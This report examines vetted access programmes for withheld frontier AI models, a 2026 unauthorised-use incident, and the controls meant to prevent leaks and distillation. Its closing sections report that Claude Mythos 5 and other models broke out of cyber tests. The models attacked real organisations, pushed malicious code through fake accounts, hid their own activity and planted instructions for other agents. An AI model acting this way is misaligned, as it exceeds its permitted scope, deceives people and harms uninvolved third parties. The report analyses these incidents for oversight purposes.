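| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; monitoring for unusual activity; a security check before access begins |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically; regular reviews; checklists for the end of a project |

The security keys and expiring logins in the last two rows offer the most protection relative to the burden they impose. Both are standard elsewhere and burden researchers very little. They also protect every type of access, because a stolen or forgotten login lets a stranger do whatever its owner could. The risk is real for withheld models, since people without approval used Mythos Preview in April 2026.

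Enclaves and blocks on exports stop evaluators from copying the weights directly. They do much less to prevent distillation if evaluators are allowed to take the model's answers away. An enclave that releases only test scores would prevent this, but many researchers need to read the answers. Watermarks may help a developer prove that someone trained on its model's outputs, but only after the copy has been made.

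That leaves volume limits and the review of query patterns. Volume limits needn't interfere with most audits. Anthropic's test of its own audit used about 2,100 transcripts for five models, compared with 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's first reported campaign. Some research on model internals uses more transcripts. FAR.AI's lie-detection study used 163,016, more than DeepSeek's total. But training a probe mainly requires running the model on existing transcripts, while distillation requires new answers, so a cap on the text the model generates would hinder distillation more than this research.

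Pattern review is harder to reconcile with safety testing. Anthropic says the signs of distillation are huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. A capability test can look much the same on a smaller scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If a company did this to an evaluator by mistake, the evaluator could publish wrong results without knowing it. Developers that follow the advice would have to exempt approved testers, or at least tell them when altered answers have affected their results.

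Reviewers also see the evaluator's prompts. Time limits can stop an audit before the auditors find anything, as happened with one of the models in AISI's sandbagging game.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, but their list of controls has no entry for model manipulation. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under safety bypass. It keeps a researcher's changes in a private version of the model, so a backdoor or a removed safeguard can't affect other users. The researcher can still misuse that version until the developer deletes it.

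## Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted cyber defenders

The largest vetted access programmes so far serve people who protect software rather than people who study AI. Anthropic started with a short list of organisations it chose, while OpenAI let in anyone who could prove their identity and a legitimate purpose. By October 2026, Anthropic was using both approaches.

### Project Glasswing

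Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it presented Claude Mythos Preview. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

Anthropic's launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples of flaws the model had already found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models this capable, and that defenders should repair the most important software first. It planned to test new safeguards on a less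 dangerous Claude Opus model before offering such abilities to everyone.

Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. They agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

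These credits were large enough that a partner could have copied a useful amount of the model's behaviour without exceeding its share. At the listed price, $100 million buys at most 800 billion output tokens, or 16 billion for each of 50 partners. DeepSeek's first reported distillation campaign collected perhaps 150 million tokens from Claude, about a hundredth of one partner's share. Anthropic therefore had to rely on choosing trustworthy partners and monitoring what they did.

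On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

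### What the partners found

By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

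Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
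| Of those, patched | 75 |

About one in ten of the flaws that people checked was a false alarm, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic doesn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model rated them with the same accuracy, about 6,200 would be serious. Nobody had checked some of the 530 reported flaws, because some maintainers asked to receive the model's findings directly.

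Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic explains that most of the reports were recent, that it may have missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic was holding another 827 confirmed flaws that it rated as serious but hadn't yet reported. Anyone who stole that list could have attacked the software without the model.

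The blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around "legit" cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) gives a later and much larger total for the partners, 129,000 verified findings by October, but warns that a verified flaw isn't necessarily a fixed one. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider programme for critical infrastructure on 8 October, it conceded that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts see fixing flaws as the bottleneck.

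Glasswing has revealed much more about flaws in software than about the model. Partners send prompts and read outputs, and Anthropic selected them for the systems they protect. Some research on the model was still published during this period. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measured the model's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In June, Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to admit next.

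### One model with two sets of safeguards

The public had no version of Mythos Preview until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights but differ in the classifiers that check each request.

When the classifiers flag a Fable 5 user's request as related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, the cyber classifiers don't trigger this switch, so the stronger Mythos 5 answers.

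The classifiers sharply reduce Fable 5's performance on hacking tasks. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* repeats Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test with Firefox vulnerabilities and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, another set of security tasks, while Fable 5 scored zero on both. For these tests, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to get around the classifiers. The tests therefore measured how thoroughly the classifiers block straightforward requests, but not how well they resist a determined attacker.

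The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Mythos 5.2 is therefore withheld in a weaker sense than Mythos Preview was. Anthropic now withholds only permission to use certain abilities of a model that anyone can otherwise use. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2, so restricting the Mythos version doesn't protect the weights. A member of the public who can get past Fable's classifiers also doesn't need a vetted account. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

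Vetted access is also now useful for fewer kinds of research. A researcher who studies flattery or deception in everyday tasks can probably learn almost as much from Fable 5.2 as from Mythos 5.2, but measuring what the model can do in a cyberattack requires Mythos.

### Whether cloud access creates more copies

Glasswing partners could access Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each cloud company held a copy of the model's weights, thieves would have had more places to steal them from.

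Anthropic lists these routes in its announcements and programme rules but doesn't say where the weights are stored. A customer who uses the model through Amazon's website gets only its answers, and the servers could belong to either company. The rules show that the routes differ in who can see the traffic. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review of suspicious activity that Anthropic normally requires. This suggests Anthropic has less control there, but it doesn't show who stores the model.

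The question of extra copies matters less for Mythos 5.2. The public model, Fable 5.2, has the same weights, so a cloud service that already hosts it wouldn't need another copy for vetted users, though a separate set of servers might. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden...* (2026) announced that American public bodies could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud region for government work. If that region runs the model on its own machines, the weights are in at least one more place, though Amazon may already have had them. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart, so any copies that cloud companies held in April existed only for the vetted programme.

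### How a tier changes what the model answers

Anthropic has run a second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, since April. At first it relaxed the safeguards on the public Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

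| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
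| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business registration; description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as certificates or published work | Also authority to test such systems; review together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a hospital's security team suspects a flaw in its file server. Anyone can ask a public Claude model to review the code and repair a known problem. A public model may block a request to confirm that an attacker could use the flaw, but a model with Defense Access should help. A penetration tester who wants a finished exploit needs Red Team Access. Specialized Access is for teams whose work Red Team Access still blocks, such as those that test the systems banks use to transfer money to each other. No tier allows mass destruction of data,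 extortion or physical damage.

A classifier can detect a request for an exploit, but the text doesn't show whether the sender has permission to attack the system. Vetting supplies some of that information, so the same request can get different answers depending on who sends it. One security researcher, writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

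Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out the current rules, says that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work. This makes a tier less suitable for capability tests than a helpful-only model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Applicants must pass identity checks, and the programme has several levels with different limits on what the model will do. It has admitted thousands of individuals. OpenAI later started a broader cyber defence programme called Daybreak.

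Approved defenders can get special versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which defenders use to find bugs, study malware and learn how attacks work. OpenAI's vetting controlled how much a user could do with a known model. The restricted version had a public counterpart, as Mythos 5.2 does and Mythos Preview didn't, so outsiders could study the ordinary version.

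A more recent model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a benchmark of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, according to results published by Anthropic. But the two models faced different tasks, so the scores don't show which is better at hacking.

### Access for biologists

Both companies also have programmes for biology, where the same knowledge can help someone design a medicine or a weapon. OpenAI offers vetted users GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research. Anthropic gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public, because the first version of Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

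Honest researchers can lose a lot without access. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. It planned to admit a small number of researchers from different life science organisations. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that writes about AI in the drug industry, Mythos 5.1 was available by invitation in September. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

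Mythos therefore has different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's original plan for biologists removed the biology safeguards and kept the cyber ones, while the version for approved security teams removes the cyber safeguards and keeps the biology ones. This limits the damage a single dishonest user or stolen account can do, but a researcher who studies how dangers in the two fields might combine would need both kinds of approval.

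### An invited list or open applications

A developer that invites a short list of organisations can concentrate on the software that most people depend on. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, every user who installs the update benefits, even without access to Mythos. The developer can also get to know each partner and help it handle the results. But it has to guess which organisations will do the most useful work. In the first two months of Glasswing, most hospitals, small companies and independent researchers had no access, and nearly all the named launch partners were large American companies.

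Programmes that admit people by verifying their identity are open to those a company wouldn't think to invite. Someone who hunts for bugs alone, or maintains a small but widely used program at weekends, can apply to OpenAI's programme or Anthropic's Defense Access. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Once verified, they can use Mythos 5.2, whereas in April people needed an invitation to use a Mythos model.

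An identity check can't establish whether someone will behave well. It mainly deters people who fear being caught and makes it harder to open many fake accounts, but a person working under their own name for a hostile government might pass. The check also excludes some honest people. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether an applicant's surroundings create a risk that someone could compel them to share access, so a capable defender may fail because of where they live. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

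If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people could use the least restricted version, which is in the same range as the thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programme. Organisations may screen their employees better than a developer can screen strangers, but people without approval still used Mythos Preview in April, even though Glasswing had invited only a short list of organisations.

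After admitting users, Anthropic normally keeps their data for 30 days, runs automated checks for misuse and has people review suspicious cases. Administrators assign access to particular users, and if an organisation on the company's developer platform exceeds its limit in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. From 15 December, even users in the lowest tier must use login methods that resist phishing and give up long-lived access keys, which are easy to steal.

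These checks have gaps. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and a promise to use company devices is weaker evidence than an inspection. Some customers are exempt from data retention, so Anthropic has less chance to spot an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI has the same problem, because it can use proof of identity to remove someone from the programme only after monitoring has shown that they should be removed.

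Since August, Anthropic has also let business customers run the model on their own code without prompting it directly, through a product called Claude Security that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because a user can't steer the model towards an attack. It probably is, although an attacker who obtained the list of flaws could still use it. The product may be enough for a company that wants to repair its software, but it is nearly useless to a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves, because the researcher can't choose the prompts or see the raw answers.

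### Criticism of the limits

Security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. He also thought something was "fishy" about the data and said Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

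Anthropic's May report, published before Schneier's post, explains the secrecy by pointing out that security researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users have time to update. This justifies hiding the details of unrepaired flaws, but not every gap in the data. Publishing how many of the 10,000 flaws each partner had confirmed, and how Anthropic counted duplicates, would not have helped any attacker. The AISI and Mozilla results are evidence against Schneier's view of the model's ability, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the money and expert attention that came with it.

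Others worry about the power this gives Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios wrote in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets both companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and a rival security firm without access could fall behind even if its staff were just as good.

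The prices are only weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so vetted users pay no premium per token. It has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, on top of the earlier $100 million. But credits bring in future customers, and security firms that build their products on Mythos will find it harder to switch to another provider. Anthropic can benefit commercially from a restriction that is also justified on safety grounds.

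AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, and quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Two rivals adopting the same policy makes the limits harder to dismiss as one company's marketing and suggests that the danger is real, though both also have an interest in selling access on their own terms.

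Anthropic has responded to the charge of unfairness mainly by widening access. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and by October it had opened applications and published its criteria. This partly answered RUSI's questions from that summer about who draws up the tiers and what rejected applicants can do. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its rules don't offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

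In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. So far, the main outside influence on admission has been the US government, which helps review applicants for the top tier. It also had to approve the return of Mythos 5 in June, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026).

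## The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Claude Mythos Preview without approval since 7 April, the day Anthropic presented the model and said it was too good at hacking to release.

### What happened

The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's access with what it knew about Anthropic's other models to guess where to find Mythos Preview. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier data breach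 at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

The use went on for at least 14 days. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group still had access, but it relied on Bloomberg's report from two days earlier. It's unclear when the access ended.

Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, for tasks such as building simple websites, but avoided hacking. Drawing on Bloomberg's account, Hart (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that the members avoided it because they mainly wanted to play with a new model and because hacking might have alerted Anthropic.

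The evidence for these points varies a lot:

| Point | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| People without approval used the model | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg | Firm |
| They came in through a vendor environment | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic's statement refers to a report of this | Fairly firm |
| They started on 7 April | Bloomberg's source and documents | Plausible, but Anthropic didn't confirm it |
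| They did no hacking | Bloomberg's source | The group's word |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | Unconfirmed |
| The activity stayed within the vendor environment | Anthropic's statement | The company's early view |

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems. Anthropic made this statement when the story broke, so it covers only what the company had noticed by then. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the claim about other unreleased models, which would be more serious if true, because a weakness that exposed several models would be harder to explain as a mistake made in the rush of one launch.

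No published conclusion of the inquiry has been found. On 31 August, Anthropic announced security changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but presented them as a response to later incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the autumn it also introduced stricter login rules for approved cyber defenders. Those rules apply to customers in the vetted programme, whereas the account used in April belonged to a contractor's employee. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has closed the route the group used or only that account.

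### What the group gained

Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights. The group was able to use the model, and Anthropic could end that use by closing an account. Meta could not cut off access this way after LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023.

The group probably didn't collect enough text to copy the model's abilities either. If five members each sent 100 prompts a day for 14 days, they would have received 7,000 answers, less than 5% of the 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's first reported distillation campaign.

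Hacking requires far fewer answers from the model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had working exploits by morning. The Discord group had access for at least 14 nights. It might not have done as well as the engineers, who had Anthropic's own tools and computing power, and nobody has said publicly which safeguards applied in the vendor environment. But if the members had sought and obtained even one exploit, they could have kept it even if their account was then closed.

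The incident seems to have done little harm, mostly because of who the intruders were. Pia Hüsch, a researcher at RUSI, told Hart that the lack of serious consequences seemed "a bit lucky".

### Which controls failed

The login seems to have been genuine. The hardware security keys that Hurel and colleagues recommend would stop a thief who has learned someone's password, but they are less useful if the account's owner lets other people in. It isn't clear whether that happened here. The Next Web says only that the contractor's employee appears to have been involved, at least in part.

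A second failure probably concerned permissions. If Anthropic had approved the employee to use Mythos Preview, the group wouldn't have needed to guess where the model was. Most likely, the account was meant for other models and no system checked whether it was approved for this one, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If so, the contractor's staff were kept away from Mythos Preview mainly because they didn't know its location, which is poor protection when a company names its models' locations consistently.

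Lukasz Olejnik, a security specialist, told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the industry had dealt with routinely for 20 years. Anthropic also had a specific warning, because the Mercor breach was public knowledge before the launch. It could have moved its models or, better, checked every request against a list of people approved for that particular model. Such a check would not have hindered honest evaluators.

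It is harder to say who was responsible for the vendor environment. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls, which suggests that the vendor ran the environment. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes it as the computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors, which sounds more like a system Anthropic ran itself. Depending on which is right, Anthropic either trusted a contractor too much or failed to secure its own system.

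Detection failed in either case. Olejnik pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, yet a journalist uncovered the access. Automated misuse checks were unlikely to flag someone building a simple website. Checking who was using the model was more likely to work, since only about 50 organisations and some testers were supposed to have it. Still, if the contractor's staff were legitimately using the same environment, a few extra people might not have stood out.

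This seems the most serious of the failures, because it leaves open whether there were other intruders. Hüsch and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* raise that possibility. The group Bloomberg found was willing to show a reporter what it could do, and a group that kept quiet could have kept using the model for longer.

Publicity may have added to the danger. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to break in. A developer could avoid this by keeping quiet about its strongest models, but outsiders could not then ask for access to them or question how the developer uses them. Secrecy can also fail, as it did when Fortune revealed Mythos before the launch, after Anthropic left details about it in a database that anyone could read.

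### Whether the vetted tier was at fault

None of the organisations Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing is known to have been involved in the April incident. The access came through a company working for Anthropic, and developers use such contractors whether or not they run a vetted programme. On that reading, the incident reflects a risk that withheld models carry even without such a programme, and gives little evidence of how much Glasswing added to that risk.

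The contractor evaluated Anthropic's models, but SiliconANGLE doesn't say what kind of evaluation this was. The vendor could have been a firm that pays people to rate chatbot answers, or a specialist laboratory much like the outside testers who were supposed to have Mythos Preview. If it was a laboratory, the incident would count against outside testing after all. The timing is also a complication, because the group got in on the day of the launch and Anthropic may have made the model reachable from the vendor environment only as part of that launch.

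David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. That is true of vetted programmes in general, though the first known leak didn't come from one of those people.

The distinction matters to researchers because admitting fewer partners in response would have lost Anthropic useful work without affecting the route the group used. Per-model permissions and better monitoring of contractors would address that route.

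### How the risk grows with the number of accounts

Lindner's point follows from the same calculation that applies to people who hold a copy of the weights. If each of *n* accounts independently has a small chance *p* of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has published a real one. Fifty accounts would be about one for each organisation that had Mythos Preview in April, and 200 would be about one for each organisation that had it after the expansion in June. Five thousand accounts would cover 25 people at each of those 200 organisations.

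| Yearly chance per account | 50 accounts | 200 accounts | 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% | Nearly 100% |

Good security can keep the chance of a compromise low with 50 accounts, but this is very hard with 5,000. To hold the yearly chance of any compromise at 5% across 5,000 accounts, the developer would have to reduce the yearly risk for each account to about one in 100,000. A developer running a programme of that size should expect some accounts to be compromised and plan for it.

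How long an intruder keeps access depends on how quickly the developer notices. At a 0.1% annual risk per account, 5,000 accounts would produce about five compromises a year. If each lasted 14 days, as the April one did at a minimum, unauthorised users would have access for a total of 70 days a year. If the developer caught each one within a day, the total would fall to five days. Shrinking the programme would achieve the same reduction only if the developer cut the 5,000 accounts to about 360. Faster detection can therefore preserve a lot of legitimate access, although it wouldn't help much against an intruder who needs only one night.

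The formula treats accounts as independent, which they aren't really. A weakness at one vendor can expose all of that vendor's accounts, and the Mercor breach revealed information that would have helped anyone looking for Anthropic's models. When accounts tend to fail together, the chance of at least one compromise is lower than the table shows, but a single incident can be much larger. The count also has to include everyone who can reach the model. A developer that counted only its Glasswing partners in *n* would have left out the account involved in the April incident.

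### Whether governments already had access

In the same interview, Lindner also said that if a random group on Discord could get in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no evidence beyond that inference.

The inference has some merit. Intelligence services have more money, skill and patience than hobbyists, and could try to recruit a contractor's employee rather than happening to know one. Anthropic's models had attracted state hackers before. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* covers an earlier Anthropic report of this, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as an accusation without evidence. But those hackers used models that Anthropic sold to the public, so the episode is evidence of their interest but not of their ability to reach a withheld model.

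In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a second claim, from one unnamed person, that the White House suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised the matter in their talks with the company about the export limits.

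*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives a different version of the claim. It says the same outlet had reported a suspicion that the group used a jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable 5, which anyone could buy access to at the time. If this version is correct, the group may never have used a restricted account, and the incident would concern weak safeguards on a public model.

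Some evidence points the other way, but it is weak. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China privately feared Mythos as a model it couldn't access. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But a spy service that had the model would be unlikely to tell the officials who worry about it, and Anthropic hadn't noticed the Discord group either until a reporter asked.

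For the same reason, the lack of public evidence should change people's minds only a little. Suppose someone in April put the chance that a foreign state had got in at 30%, and the chance that such a break-in would become public by December at 20%. Hearing nothing by then should lower their estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%. Lindner may turn out to be right, but he stated as fact something he could only have guessed.

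## Mythos 5's actions on the internet during a British government test

In July 2026, while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to get the code accepted. AISI had permission to use the model, unlike the people in the April incident, who used a withheld model without approval.

### How AISI set up the test

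AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model had to break in and find a hidden piece of data, called the flag. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each model worked as an agent. It wrote commands, which software on AISI's machines carried out. AISI had isolated these machines from its other systems but left them connected to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests.

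Nobody told the models to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. Before the test, it hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also ruled out the solution AISI had intended. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the mistake made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the model's behavior, because the model also broke out of the exercise in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

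### What the model did

AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst sequence began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge inside the range. According to Constantin, the model found that a machine there contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might download software from, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a malicious change to their code, then used several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

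Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. In one run it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and reused its accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). Because some runs built on earlier ones, this figure is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would include such actions.

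AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited real-world effect and several attempts nearly succeeded. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users the model had contacted. A summary of AISI's technical report in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says Mythos 5 did not find the flag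 in any of these runs, partly because it ran out of tokens.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic was already investigating similar cases. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

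All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises like AISI's. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Who was affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Third parties | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |
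| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | The company, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems that ran it, one of which led the model into a security company's database | Wrote that it was in a simulation and carried on |
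| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The first search found six offending runs, about one in 23,500. Failures this rare still harmed three organisations because developers run so many tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement hadn't noticed.

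### Whose environment failed

AISI ran the test in its own research environment and chose to leave internet access on. The incident is therefore an example of the risk added by giving outside organizations access to a model.

The other four incidents arose from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic regularly ran these exercises before releasing models. It wrote the prompts, but a contractor called Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic says the open connection was in Irregular's environment and resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the runs, and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. These incidents could have happened even if Anthropic had never given independent researchers or governments access to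 its models.

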